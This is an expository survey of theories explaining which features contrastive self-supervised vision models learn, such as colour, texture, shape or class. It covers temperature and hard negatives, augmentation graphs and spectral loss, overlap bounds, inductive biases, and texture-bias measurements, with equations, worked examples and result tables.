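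The experiments varied the temperature and the choice of negatives. *Hard negatives* are negatives that are difficult for the network to tell apart from the anchor, and a sampling method can give them more weight. With a high temperature and little emphasis on hard negatives, the encoders represented colour well but shape and texture badly. With a low temperature or a strong emphasis on hard negatives, shape and texture improved and colour got worse. Colour had an initial advantage because a linear classifier could already recognise it well from the output of a network with random weights. On STL-digits, harder matching improved object recognition but made digit recognition worse. With the easiest matching, object recognition was worse after training than before it.

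Temperature affects which features the network learns because the loss weights each negative by the exponential of its similarity to the anchor divided by the temperature. If one negative has a similarity of 0.9 and another has 0.1, the more similar one gets about 5 times as much weight at a temperature of 0.5 (exp(0.8/0.5)), and about 9 million times as much at 0.05 (exp(0.8/0.05)). When the network groups images by colour, the most similar negatives are those with the anchor's colour. A low temperature then concentrates training on images that colour can't separate, so the network has to use shape or texture. The MultiDigits results fit this explanation, since the network learned the small digit much better at a temperature of 0.05 than at 0.2.

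Proposition 2 explains why colour gets worse. It shows that in the extreme case where an anchor, its positive and all its negatives share the same value of a feature, every encoder with the lowest possible loss suppresses that feature. In the arrow example, suppose the network only compares arrows of the same hue. The loss is lowest when the red arrows and the green arrows are each spread evenly around the whole circle, so an arrow's hue can't be determined from its position.

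In practice, low temperatures and hard negatives only give more weight to similar images, so they can weaken the colour feature without removing it. Robinson and colleagues proposed a training method called implicit feature modification to reduce this trade-off. Their propositions describe encoders that have reached the minimum of the loss, but don't show which of these encoders ordinary training will produce. Two other theories address this question by analysing the augmentations and the training process.

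### Feature decoupling

Wen and Li (2021), in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, study artificial images of the form

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

$Mz$ is a *sparse signal*, a sum of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary $M$. The list $z$ records which patterns are present, and almost all its entries are zero. In a photograph, the patterns might be object parts such as ears and wheels. The term $\xi$ is *dense noise*, a random value at every pixel, and in total it is much larger than the signal.

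The noise also identifies each image, because it is different in every one. The patterns recur across many images, so they are less useful for telling images apart, but they determine the labels in the later task. Wen and Li prove that if training uses no augmentation, so that the two views are identical, the representation of an image becomes almost the same as the representation of its noise alone. The training loss approaches zero, yet a linear classifier on the representation fails however many labelled images it is trained on.

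Wen and Li's augmentation, RandomMask, randomly assigns about half the pixels to one view and the rest to the other. The noise is independent across pixels, so the noise in one view gives no information about the noise in the other. Each dictionary pattern covers many pixels, so it appears in both views. They prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained on these views, learns the patterns and ignores nearly all the noise. In what they call *feature decoupling*, the augmentation breaks the link between the unwanted features of the two views, and the network learns from the features that are still linked.

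They also visualised what networks learned from CIFAR-10. Without augmentation, the features looked meaningless. With cropping and resizing alone, some meaningful features appeared, but a dense mixture of colours remained. Adding colour distortion removed some of the mixed colours and made edges and shapes much clearer. In AlexNet, an older convolutional network, colour distortion also made each image activate fewer neurons. Supervised training gave similarly sparse activity with or without colour distortion.

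The model's noise describes colour in real photographs poorly. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so if RandomMask split a picture of a lawn between two views, both would still be green. Colour would survive this augmentation, as the model's dictionary patterns do, so the theory implies that the network should learn it. The CIFAR-10 visualisations are consistent with this, since colour remained prominent until Wen and Li added an augmentation that changed it directly.

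Feature decoupling therefore plausibly explains why cropping needs to be combined with colour distortion. But the evidence from real images is mostly visual, and Wen and Li call for more realistic models of images and for deeper networks. The theory also doesn't explain why DINOv2 lost so little accuracy when Moutakanni and colleagues applied the same colour changes to every view of an image.

### Simplicity bias

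*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple functions even when more complex ones fit the data equally well. Xue, Joshi and colleagues use this bias to explain feature suppression in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023). Among the encoders that minimise the loss, they count the one with the smallest weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) as the simplest.

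The artificial images have a class feature (such as dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not) and one of several irrelevant features (such as the background). The encoder is linear, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The model is trained with the spectral contrastive loss, which replaces InfoNCE's exponentials with squared similarities and is easier to analyse.

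The paper's Theorem 5.1 covers encoders with too few output dimensions to represent every feature. Some encoders that minimise the loss still represent the class, but the simplest one keeps only the features that vary most across the images, because those best distinguish the images from one another. For example, suppose an encoder has three output dimensions, and the variances are 1 for the subclass, 0.8 and 0.7 for two backgrounds, and 0.64 for the class. The theorem ranks these variances together with a fixed value of 1, so the three largest values are 1, 1 and 0.8. The class is not among them, so the simplest encoder ignores it.

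In simulations with linear encoders, gradient descent behaved as the theorem predicts. The class feature faded from the weights when an irrelevant feature had a larger variance. If the two variances were equal, the result differed between runs.

The theorem implies that a larger representation should reduce this type of suppression. Xue and colleagues tested this by widening a ResNet-18, which also enlarges its representation, and using versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with one or two random bits added. For CIFAR-100, the finer labels are the usual 100 classes, and the broader labels are groups of those classes.

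| Width setting | CIFAR-10, finer labels (%) | CIFAR-10, broader labels (%) | CIFAR-100, finer labels (%) | CIFAR-100, broader labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.4 | 86.7 | 11.7 | 23.5 |
| 64 | 72.0 | 96.8 | 34.1 | 52.3 |
| 128 | 76.7 | 97.7 | 38.5 | 57.4 |

Accuracy rose in every column, but a wider network can also compute more complex features, so the gain may not come entirely from the larger representation.

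A larger representation doesn't always help. Theorem 5.4 covers the case where each image has its own irrelevant feature, and augmentation disturbs the class but leaves that feature intact. The simplest encoder then ignores the class, however many output dimensions it has. Enlarging the representation also didn't solve the problem in an experiment on MNIST with 15 random bits. Cropping a photograph can create similar conditions, for example when one view cuts off a dog's head but both views keep the green of the lawn.

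Both theorems describe the encoder with the smallest norm, and researchers don't know whether gradient descent always finds it. Xue and colleagues note that there is no consensus even for matrix factorisation, the simpler problem to which they relate contrastive learning. The theorems also apply only to linear encoders, although the experiments with deep networks show similar behaviour.

A simulation by Wu and colleagues suggests that the variance of individual features isn't always a good guide. Each example consisted of 18 numbers. The first two placed it on one of two C-shaped curves, one for each class, and the other sixteen were random. The researchers made positive pairs by adding a little noise to all 18 numbers, then trained an encoder with one hidden layer. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 58.0 per cent with SimCLR's loss and 85.3 per cent with a loss that compares the variation between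 examples with the variation between views of the same example. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

The paper's formulas give variances of about 137 and 61 for the two informative numbers, compared with 5 for each random number. A network that always preferred the features with the largest variance would have kept the informative pair. But the sixteen random numbers together are better for matching views. If both views receive independent noise and all the numbers are roughly normally distributed, the random numbers share about 14 bits between the views, while the informative pair shares only 5 or 6. The result is weak evidence because it comes from a single reported run, but it fits the RandBit finding that features with more shared information can crowd out the rest.

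Research on supervised learning suggests that the amount of data also affects which feature a model learns. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning with compressing a dataset. A complex rule takes more bits to describe, but it may predict the labels better and so leave fewer bits to store for each image. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits and leaves 0.5 bits per image, while a shape rule takes 10,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The shape rule gives the shorter total description once there are more than 24,750 images.

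On a partly artificial benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks moved between features in the order this theory predicts. By the same reasoning, contrastive learning is less likely to move past a perfect shortcut. If a planted number already identifies every positive, a shape rule can't improve the predictions, and adding more images of the same type won't change that.

### Can low-level statistics minimise the loss on real images?

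In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) start from the fact that the relation between neighbouring pixels in large photograph collections is about the same in every part of the frame, instead of inventing separate features. They use this to calculate the best representation for a loss that equals InfoNCE up to a constant when there are unlimited negatives and the representations are normally distributed.

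The calculation uses *spatial frequencies*, the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to an image. The strength of the waves at each frequency, called power, is a low-level statistic. Fur and grass have a lot of power at high (fine) frequencies, while a clear sky has most of its power at low (coarse) ones.

Torralba and Weiss first consider three mild augmentations: a shift in which pixels leaving one side return on the other, a change in brightness and contrast, and a blur that removes only the highest frequencies. They prove that a representation can reach the lowest possible loss by measuring only the power at a set of lower frequencies, provided it rescales the measurements so that they all vary equally across the dataset.

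Each augmentation leaves this representation unchanged. Shifting an image doesn't change the power at any frequency. Changing the brightness affects only the image's average value, which the representation leaves out, and giving every vector the same length cancels any change in contrast. The blur doesn't change the lower frequencies. The two views therefore get identical vectors, and the rescaling spreads the vectors of different images evenly. Any set of lower frequencies works equally well, whether or not it helps to recognise objects. This is a concrete counterpart to Proposition 1 that uses texture statistics found in real photographs.

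Small networks trained by gradient descent came close to this solution. Torralba and Weiss used one convolutional layer with 256 filters, averaged each filter's response over the image and reduced the result to 32 numbers. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the filters became wave patterns. With colour images, each filter responded to only one of brightness, red-green contrast or blue-yellow contrast.

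Contrastive training improved nearest-neighbour accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with random filters. For most augmentations, though, a standard statistical rescaling of the pixels did about as well without contrastive training. When stronger augmentations combined horizontal flips, crops of varying size and shape, and nonlinear colour changes, the filters responded to small local patterns and the representation captured more than the rescaling did.

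These networks are much simpler than those in ordinary use. A single layer followed by an average over the whole image can capture little beyond texture and colour, so the experiments don't show that a deep network would learn only these features. The proof does show that, with mild augmentations, a deep network could learn only these features without increasing its loss. Torralba and Weiss also found that gradient descent influences which of the equally good solutions a network reaches, but their theory doesn't predict which one.

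## When do pixel-similar images end up grouped together?

Augmentation sometimes produces nearly the same view from two different photographs. For example, tight crops of a red car's door and a red bird's breast may both be plain red patches. Training pulls each patch towards the other views of its own photograph. Because the network gives almost identical patches almost identical vectors, training also pulls the car and the bird towards each other. In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) describe all such links between images as a graph and use it to work out which images contrastive learning will place close together.

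### The augmentation graph

The nodes of the *augmentation graph* are all the views that augmentation could produce from any image that might occur, including images outside the training set. The weight of the edge between two views $x$ and $x'$ is the probability of getting that pair by drawing an image at random and making two views of it:

$$w_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\left[\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar{x})\,\mathcal{A}(x'\mid\bar{x})\right]$$

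Here $\bar{x}$ is the original image, $\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar{x})$ is the probability that augmentation turns it into $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog usually have a weight of almost zero, because hardly any photograph could produce both. Two views that differ only in slight blur or colour can have a higher weight if the augmentations include blurring and recolouring, so the choice of augmentations determines which kinds of similarity create strong edges.

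A chain of other images can also link two photographs. Two very different pictures of French bulldogs may never produce the same view, but HaoChen and colleagues expect intermediate bulldog pictures to connect them. Contrastive learning can then bring the two together even though no positive pair contains both.

### Four images that share colours and classes

Suppose there are only four possible views, all equally common: a red car, a blue car, a red bird and a blue bird. If one view in a positive pair is the red car, the other is the red car again with probability 0.6, the red bird with probability 0.3 and the blue car with probability 0.1. It is never the blue bird, which shares neither colour nor class. The other three views follow the same pattern. With the views in the order just given, the probabilities form the matrix

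$$\bar{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.6 & 0 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0 & 0.6 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.3 & 0.1 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the graph's *normalised adjacency matrix*. In general, its entries are the weights $w_{xx'}$ divided by $\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}$, where $w_x$ is the total weight of the edges at $x$.

An *eigenvector* of the matrix is a list of numbers, one for each view, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the matrix. The scaling factor is the *eigenvalue*. For example, one list encodes colour by assigning 1 to red views and −1 to blue views. Multiplying the red car's row by this list gives 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the blue car's row gives −0.8. The other rows follow the same pattern, so the colour list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The matrix has four eigenvectors.

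| Grouping | Red car | Blue car | Red bird | Blue bird | Eigenvalue | Eigenvalue after swapping 0.3 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Colour | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Class | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Mixed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each eigenvalue is the probability that the two views of a positive pair fall in the same group, minus the probability that they don't. Positive pairs share a colour 90 per cent of the time, so the colour eigenvalue is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. They share a class 70 per cent of the time, so the class eigenvalue is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Colour has the larger eigenvalue whenever the same-colour weight exceeds the same-class weight. Recolouring might reverse the order, because it makes a red car and a blue car more likely to produce the same view.

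*A Graph-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Open-World Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) uses a similar example, a graph of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders with separate link probabilities for shared colour and shared shape. *When and How Does Known Class Help Discover Unknown Ones?* (2023) has a related example in which the second eigenvector separates images by colour or by shape. *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) analyses a graph of classes and irrelevant attributes, and concludes that spectral clustering groups images by the attribute when images sharing only that attribute have stronger links.

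### Why does training follow the leading eigenvectors?

HaoChen and colleagues designed the *spectral contrastive loss* so that minimising it recovers the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^{+})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^{-}))^{2}\big]$$

The encoder $f$ outputs $k$ numbers, $x$ and $x^{+}$ are a positive pair, and $x^{-}$ is a view drawn independently. The first term falls when positive pairs have large dot products, and the second term rises when independently drawn views have dot products far from zero.

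To see the link with the graph, suppose you want to approximate every entry of $\bar{A}$ by a dot product of two vectors, $\sqrt{w_x}f(x)$ and $\sqrt{w_{x'}}f(x')$. The total squared error is

$$\sum_{x,x'}\left(\frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}} - \sqrt{w_x w_{x'}}\,f(x)\cdot f(x')\right)^{2}$$

Multiplying out the square gives three terms. The first doesn't depend on $f$. The second is $-2w_{xx'}\,f(x)\cdot f(x')$, which sums to the first term of the loss because $w_{xx'}$ is the probability of a positive pair. The third is $w_x w_{x'}(f(x)\cdot f(x'))^{2}$, which sums to the second term of the loss because $w_x w_{x'}$ is the probability of drawing the two views independently. Minimising the loss is therefore the same as finding the best approximation to $\bar{A}$ with $k$ numbers per view. By a classical theorem of linear algebra, the best approximation uses the $k$ leading eigenvectors,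 each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

In the four-image example, a dimension that follows an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ can lower the loss by at most $\lambda^{2}$. The constant dimension lowers it by 1, colour by 0.64, class by 0.16 and the mixed grouping by 0.04. An encoder with only two outputs reaches its lowest loss, −1.64, by using one for the constant and the other for colour. Using class instead of colour would give −1.16. A third output adds class and lowers the loss to −1.80.

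A linear classifier can then separate cars from birds perfectly, but nearest neighbours still group by colour. The colour coordinate is √0.8 = 0.89 for red and −0.89 for blue, and the class coordinate is 0.63 for cars and −0.63 for birds. The red car is therefore 1.26 away from the red bird and 1.79 from the blue car.

HaoChen and colleagues' main guarantee is that a linear classifier's error rate is at most $\alpha/\rho^{2}$, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here $\alpha$ is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve when naming an image's class from a single view, and $\rho$ measures how well connected the graph is. However you split the graph into $k/2$ groups, at least one group has a share of at least $\rho$ of its edge weight leading outside. The guarantee is strong if few edges cross between classes and the graph doesn't fall into more groups than the representation has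 room for. The four-image example fails the first condition, because three in ten positive pairs join a car and a bird. HaoChen and colleagues expect such edges to be extremely rare for real photographs, since a husky and a Birman cat can hardly ever produce the same view.

### Overlap within and between classes

*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses InfoNCE with a simpler graph whose nodes are original images. An edge joins two images if augmentation can produce the same view from both. For example, crops of two different cars might both show only a tyre. If a chain of these edges connects every pair of images in a class, pulling positive pairs together eventually pulls the whole class together, even if some images share no direct edge.

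They prove that, after adjusting both losses for scale, the loss of a simple classifier exceeds the contrastive loss by at most

$$2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{p} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

The classifier compares each image with the average representation of each class. $D$ is the largest radius of any class's graph, so it is small if every class can be crossed in a few steps. $\varepsilon$ bounds the distance between the representations of a positive pair, $p$ bounds the probability that the pair's views belong to different classes, and $M$ is the number of negatives. If $D$ is 4 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the first term is 0.4. The second term is just as large if only one positive pair in a hundred mixes classes. Overlap within a class helps because it reduces $D$, but any overlap between classes raises $p$.

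When there is no overlap, a network can minimise the loss without grouping images by class. Zhang and colleagues consider a network that gives all views of an image the same vector and scatters the vectors of different images at random over the sphere. Alignment and uniformity are both perfect, so InfoNCE reaches its minimum. But the positions are unrelated to class, so with many images from $K$ equally common classes, accuracy is close to the $1/K$ expected from guessing. In this case the loss does not favour grouping images by class or by colour.

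On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues varied only the size of random crops. They made 20 views of each image in a sample, compared the views using a pretrained network's representations, and drew an edge between two images if their closest views were similar enough. With crops covering 99 to 100 per cent of the image, most images had no edges, and linear accuracy after contrastive training was 25 per cent. With crops covering 8 to 100 per cent, accuracy was 75 per cent, and 96.4 per cent of the edges joined images of the same class. With crops covering only 1 to 3 per cent, accuracy was 29 per cent, and 87.6 per cent of the edges joined images of different classes. Random edges among ten equally common classes would do so about 90 per cent of the time, so the edges from the smallest crops had almost no relation to class.

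The pattern fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't test the theory's exact condition, that two photographs can produce identical views. The edges only show that images are close in a learned representation, which may already reflect classes.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a measure of overlap that needs no labels. For each view, they check whether some view of another image is closer to it than the farthest view of its own image. The share of views for which this is true kept rising as crops became more aggressive, while accuracy rose and then fell. Without labels, the measure doesn't show whether a car overlaps with another car or with a bird. A version that compares the share before and after training followed linear accuracy much more closely on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

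### A bound with two distances

Two real photographs rarely produce exactly the same view. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* therefore replaces the edges with distances, so that views can be close without being identical. Its bound on the classification loss is

$$R_{\text{class}} \le \frac{1}{1-\tau}\Big[R_{\text{con}} - \tau\,\mathbb{E}\log(\mathrm{Col}+1) + d_{\text{between}} + d_{\text{within}}\Big]$$

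$R_{\text{class}}$ is the loss of a classifier that compares each image with the average representation of each class, and $R_{\text{con}}$ is the InfoNCE loss. The next term corrects for negatives from the anchor's own class. $\mathrm{Col}$ is the number of these negatives, and $\tau$ is the probability of at least one.

The last two terms depend directly on the augmentations. $d_{\text{between}}$ is the distance from a view of one image to the closest view of another image of the same class, averaged over views and pairs of images. $d_{\text{within}}$ is the largest distance between any two views of the same image, averaged over images. Stronger augmentation tends to reduce $d_{\text{between}}$, because images of two different cars become more likely to produce similar views, and to increase $d_{\text{within}}$, because the views of each image become more varied.

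This form of the bound assumes that the average representation of an image's views equals the representation of the unaltered image. Without that assumption, the paper's proof multiplies $d_{\text{within}}$ by 5.

A representation that groups only by colour has a large $d_{\text{between}}$ if a class contains several colours, because red cars and blue cars lie far apart. But small distances are not enough to show that an augmentation is good, because neither distance measures how close different classes are to each other. If augmentation turned every photograph into the same grey square, both distances would be zero and classification would be impossible. Only $R_{\text{con}}$ would reveal the problem, because the network couldn't pick out the positives.

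The factor in front of the bracket can also be very large. With 1,024 images in a batch and 100 equally common classes, the probability that none of the other 1,023 images shares the anchor's class is 0.99^1,023, or about 0.00003, which makes the factor about 29,000. The bound can indicate which quantities matter, but it can't predict a network's accuracy. The paper takes this factor from earlier work and notes that other treatments of same-class negatives could replace it.

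### From distances in the representation to distances in pixels

To study particular augmentations, the paper assumes that the encoder is *Lipschitz continuous*, which means that there is a constant $c$ with

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \le c\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for all views. The distance between two representations can then be at most $c$ times the distance between the pixel values. This lets the paper replace both distances in the bound with pixel distances multiplied by $c$.

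The same assumption gives another reason for pixel-similar images to be grouped together. In the earlier example of a small bird and a small aeroplane against the same sky, at most 1,200 colour values differ. If the values lie between 0 and 1, the pixel distance is at most √1,200, or 34.6. If $c$ is 0.01, the two representations can be at most 0.35 apart, whereas two vectors of length 1 can be up to 2 apart. The assumption still allows a network to give very different images the same vector. How much it restricts a real network depends on the size of $c$, which the paper doesn't estimate.

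The paper models an image as a set of regions such as windscreen, wheels and background, each with its own average colour and spread. Small crops of two different cars can both show only a wheel, in which case they differ only by the variation among wheel pixels. Larger crops that include both wheel and windscreen are harder to match, so $d_{\text{between}}$ grows. Small crops increase $d_{\text{within}}$, since one crop may show only the wheel and another crop of the same car only the windscreen.

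Colour distortion can also bring two wheels closer by matching their brightness. But the paper's calculation that this halves the distance is based on a separate brightness factor for each pixel, while the augmentation applies one factor to a whole colour channel. A single factor can cancel a difference in overall brightness but not the variation from pixel to pixel, so the distance should usually shrink by less than half. Strong colour distortion also increases $d_{\text{within}}$, because it can make one view of a wheel dark and another bright.

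The researchers trained SimCLR with a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two sets of small photographs. They varied either the range of crop sizes or the probability of colour changes and left the other settings at their defaults. On both datasets, stronger augmentation reduced the smallest distance between different images of the same class and increased the largest distance between views of one image. (Some of the paper's figure captions swap the two distances, but the theorem and the main text agree with this description.) The representations followed the same pattern throughout training.

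The setting with the smallest sum of the two distances in the representation also gave the highest linear accuracy. This supports a trade-off, but the sum weights both distances equally. With a weight of 5 on $d_{\text{within}}$, as in the bound without the extra assumption, a weaker augmentation might have had the smallest sum. The pixel measurements used only two random views of each image, so they sampled the extreme distances in the theorem instead of computing them.

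### Can a graph predict what a particular network learns?

The graph depends only on the images and the augmentations. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) argue that this isn't enough to explain what a network learns, because different networks trained with the same augmentations can learn very different representations. An *inductive bias* is a tendency of a network or training method to prefer some solutions over others.

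Their simplest example uses lists of numbers, each 1 or −1. The first few numbers determine the class. Augmentation leaves these unchanged and multiplies all the others by one random factor between 0 and 1. You can always recover the original list from the signs, so two different lists never produce the same augmented view.

| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to be ideal | 4.939 | 100 |
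| Constructed to ignore the class | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The two constructed representations tie for the lowest loss, although one allows perfect classification and the other is no better than guessing. Among the trained models, the linear one had both the highest loss and the highest accuracy. Adding weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised the two-layer network's accuracy by about 15 points but hardly changed its loss.

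Saunshi and colleagues prove that such bad solutions exist whenever views of different images never overlap and the representation has far fewer dimensions than there are images. Shuffling which image gets which vector in any representation need not raise the loss, which only requires different images to be distinguishable, but the vectors then no longer reflect class. In the four-image example, removing all overlap sets each image's self-weight to 1 and every other weight to 0. All four eigenvalues are then 1, so the colour, class and mixed groupings are equally good.

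A little overlap puts colour ahead of class again, but only slightly. With a self-weight of 0.998, a same-colour weight of 0.0015 and a same-class weight of 0.0005, the eigenvalues are 0.999 for colour and 0.997 for class. Choosing class over colour would raise the loss by only 0.004, compared with 0.48 in the original example. A slight bias towards class in the network or training method could easily outweigh that difference.

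Saunshi and colleagues tested how much real views overlap by training a ResNet-18 to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the same class had produced a given view. It was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time with both SimCLR's usual augmentations and weaker ones. They conclude that views of different images may barely overlap in practice. But HaoChen and colleagues define their graph over all images that could occur, and they expect a graph of the training images alone to be nearly empty, so a test on 5,000 images can't rule out chains of overlapping views that pass through images outside the dataset.

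Saunshi and colleagues then compared a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which mixes information between image patches without convolution or attention. With all of SimCLR's augmentations, the three reached similar accuracy on CIFAR-10 at similar loss. Removing random crops widened the differences between them. When the researchers also added a few pseudorandom pixels that identified each image and survived augmentation, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy fell almost to chance. The ResNet did not rely on the added pixels and still classified well.

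A ResNet can still take some shortcuts. In the MultiDigits experiments, it failed to learn the small digit when a much larger one was present. Saunshi and colleagues also slightly changed the ResNet and deliberately trained it to avoid the class, which produced representations with a low loss and poor accuracy even with the full set of augmentations. The similar results of the three ordinary networks therefore don't show that the augmentations alone determined what the networks learned.

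### Adding the network to the theory

In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) respond by considering only the groupings that a given type of network can produce. Their example has four clusters at the corners of a square. A linear function can separate left from right or top from bottom, but it can't put diagonally opposite corners together. If the two directions stand for colour and class, a linear function can't group the red car with the blue bird. But restricting the network to linear functions doesn't favour class over colour, because they can separate the clusters equally easily by either one.

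Augmentation can break that tie. HaoChen and Ma study a version of the number lists in which augmentation multiplies each irrelevant number by its own random factor between 0.5 and 1. A linear output that uses one of these numbers changes between the two views, which raises the loss. An output that used only the number's sign would stay the same, but a linear function can't compute the sign. They prove that a linear encoder with one output for each unchanged number then allows perfect classification. For an encoder that can compute any function, some loss-minimising solutions are useless to a linear classifier even with $2^{d-1}$ outputs, where $d$ is the length of the list (524,288 outputs for a list of 20 numbers).

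By analogy, recolouring might weaken a colour shortcut even if traces of the original colours remain, as long as the network can't easily undo the change. This would explain why colour distortion helps even though Saunshi and colleagues found that a trained classifier can still identify the source of almost every view.

A network's smoothness also affects which images it groups. HaoChen and Ma analyse Lipschitz-continuous encoders on data with many small clusters that lie close together but share no views, so the graph has no edges between them. Such an encoder still groups neighbouring clusters. This is useful if those clusters belong to the same class, as they do in HaoChen and Ma's example. If pixel-similar clusters belong to different classes, the encoder would group images that have little in common except their pixels.

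More data may not remove this dependence on the network. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) shows, in experiments with data generated from known hidden variables, that the contrastive loss can fail to recover the arrangement of those variables no matter how much data there is. This happens when the data violate what the paper calls a diversity condition, but constraints on the network's structure can compensate.

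The original theory also assumes, without proving it, that some network in use can reach the minimum of the spectral loss. Li and Neuman (2025), in *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning*, prove a version of this for images that lie on a smooth surface and an augmentation that adds random noise. As the dataset grows, the graph's eigenvectors approach smooth functions on the surface, which a network of limited size can approximate well. The network's depth needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of views, $n$. Its width grows at most roughly as $n^{m/(m+4)}$, where $m$ is the dimension of the surface. With 20 dimensions, 100 times as many views could require a network up to about 46 times as wide.

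How well the graph matches the surface depends on the settings. Li and Neuman sampled 4,000 points from a dumbbell-shaped surface, where the leading eigenvectors should separate the two ends. This worked with the settings their theory recommends, but failed when they used the same noise level to generate views and to calculate edge weights, as in HaoChen and colleagues' definition.

The proof doesn't cover cropping or recolouring. It shows that a suitable network can represent the leading eigenvectors, but not that training will find that network, so it doesn't answer Saunshi and colleagues' point that two networks with the same loss can learn different things. The proof applies to both useful and harmful groupings, so if colour varies smoothly over the surface and dominates the leading eigenvectors, a network of the same limited size can represent colour.

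## Do models trained on photographs rely on colour, texture or background?

The theory does not determine whether an ordinary trained network groups images by colour or by class, because an encoder that does either can reach nearly the same loss. Researchers have examined trained models in three main ways. They give a classifier images whose cues conflict, check which images lie close together in the representation, or train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property such as colour from the frozen representation.

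Linear probes, nearest neighbours and conflicting images can give different answers about the same model, because a representation can encode colour without grouping images by it. If one coordinate is 0.1 for red and −0.1 for blue, and the other is 1 for birds and −1 for cars, a linear probe can recover the colour perfectly, but a red bird is much closer to a blue bird than to a red car. A probe can only show that the information is present, while nearest neighbours show how strongly it affects distance. Conflicting images show which cue a particular classifier follows, which depends on how the classifier was trained as well as on the representation.

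### Texture bias in early contrastive models

A *cue-conflict image* combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The standard set, from an earlier study led by Robert Geirhos, covers 16 classes and uses style transfer, which repaints one picture with the local patterns of another. A model's *shape bias* is the share of images it classifies by shape, out of those it classifies by either shape or texture. A model with a shape bias below 50 per cent is texture-biased.

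*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight contrastive models with 24 supervised convolutional networks. The contrastive models all used the ResNet-50 design, with a linear classifier trained on top using ImageNet labels. Most had the strong texture bias already known from supervised networks, whereas people overwhelmingly classified by shape. Three versions of SimCLR were less biased, with 58.3 to 61.2 per cent of decisions based on texture, but so was the supervised network Inception-V3, at 60.7 per cent.

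Geirhos and colleagues also measured whether two classifiers make mistakes on the same images, using a score that is 0 when the overlap is no greater than chance. Pairs of people averaged 0.32. The mistakes of self-supervised and supervised networks overlapped as much as those of networks within either group, and far more than they overlapped with people's mistakes. Replacing labels with view matching apparently did little to change what the classifiers relied on. The researchers did not determine whether SimCLR's weaker texture bias came from its loss or its augmentations.

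### Does the bias come from the objective, the augmentation or the architecture?

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the effect of the training objective from that of the augmentations by training a supervised ResNet-50 with the same augmentations as SimCLR. They froze each network's convolutional layers, trained a new classifier on ImageNet labels and tested it on cue-conflict images. The "exemplar" method in the table is an older form of view matching that uses random crops and converts two-thirds of them to greyscale.

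| Training of the ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | Images classified by shape (%) | Images classified by texture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 21.9 | 13.5 | 48.2 |
| Exemplar | 14.4 | 7.5 | 44.7 |
| Rotation prediction | 32.3 | 14.2 | 29.8 |
| SimCLR | 37.0 | 17.3 | 29.4 |
| Supervised, SimCLR's augmentations | 40.4 | 23.1 | 34.0 |

SimCLR had a higher shape bias than the ordinary supervised network, but the supervised network with SimCLR's augmentations had an even higher one. The augmentations could therefore account for all of SimCLR's advantage. However, the supervised network with those augmentations was also trained on SimCLR's 1,000-epoch schedule, which may have raised its shape bias. In another experiment by the same researchers, training three times as long raised a supervised network's shape bias from 55.2 to 62.2 per cent.

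The objective still has some effect. Rotation prediction gave a higher shape bias than supervised training, perhaps because the rotation can't be inferred from a texture that looks the same in every orientation. The exemplar method gave the lowest shape bias. Its greyscale conversion removes colour but keeps texture, so the result fits the idea that view matching favours whatever the augmentations preserve.

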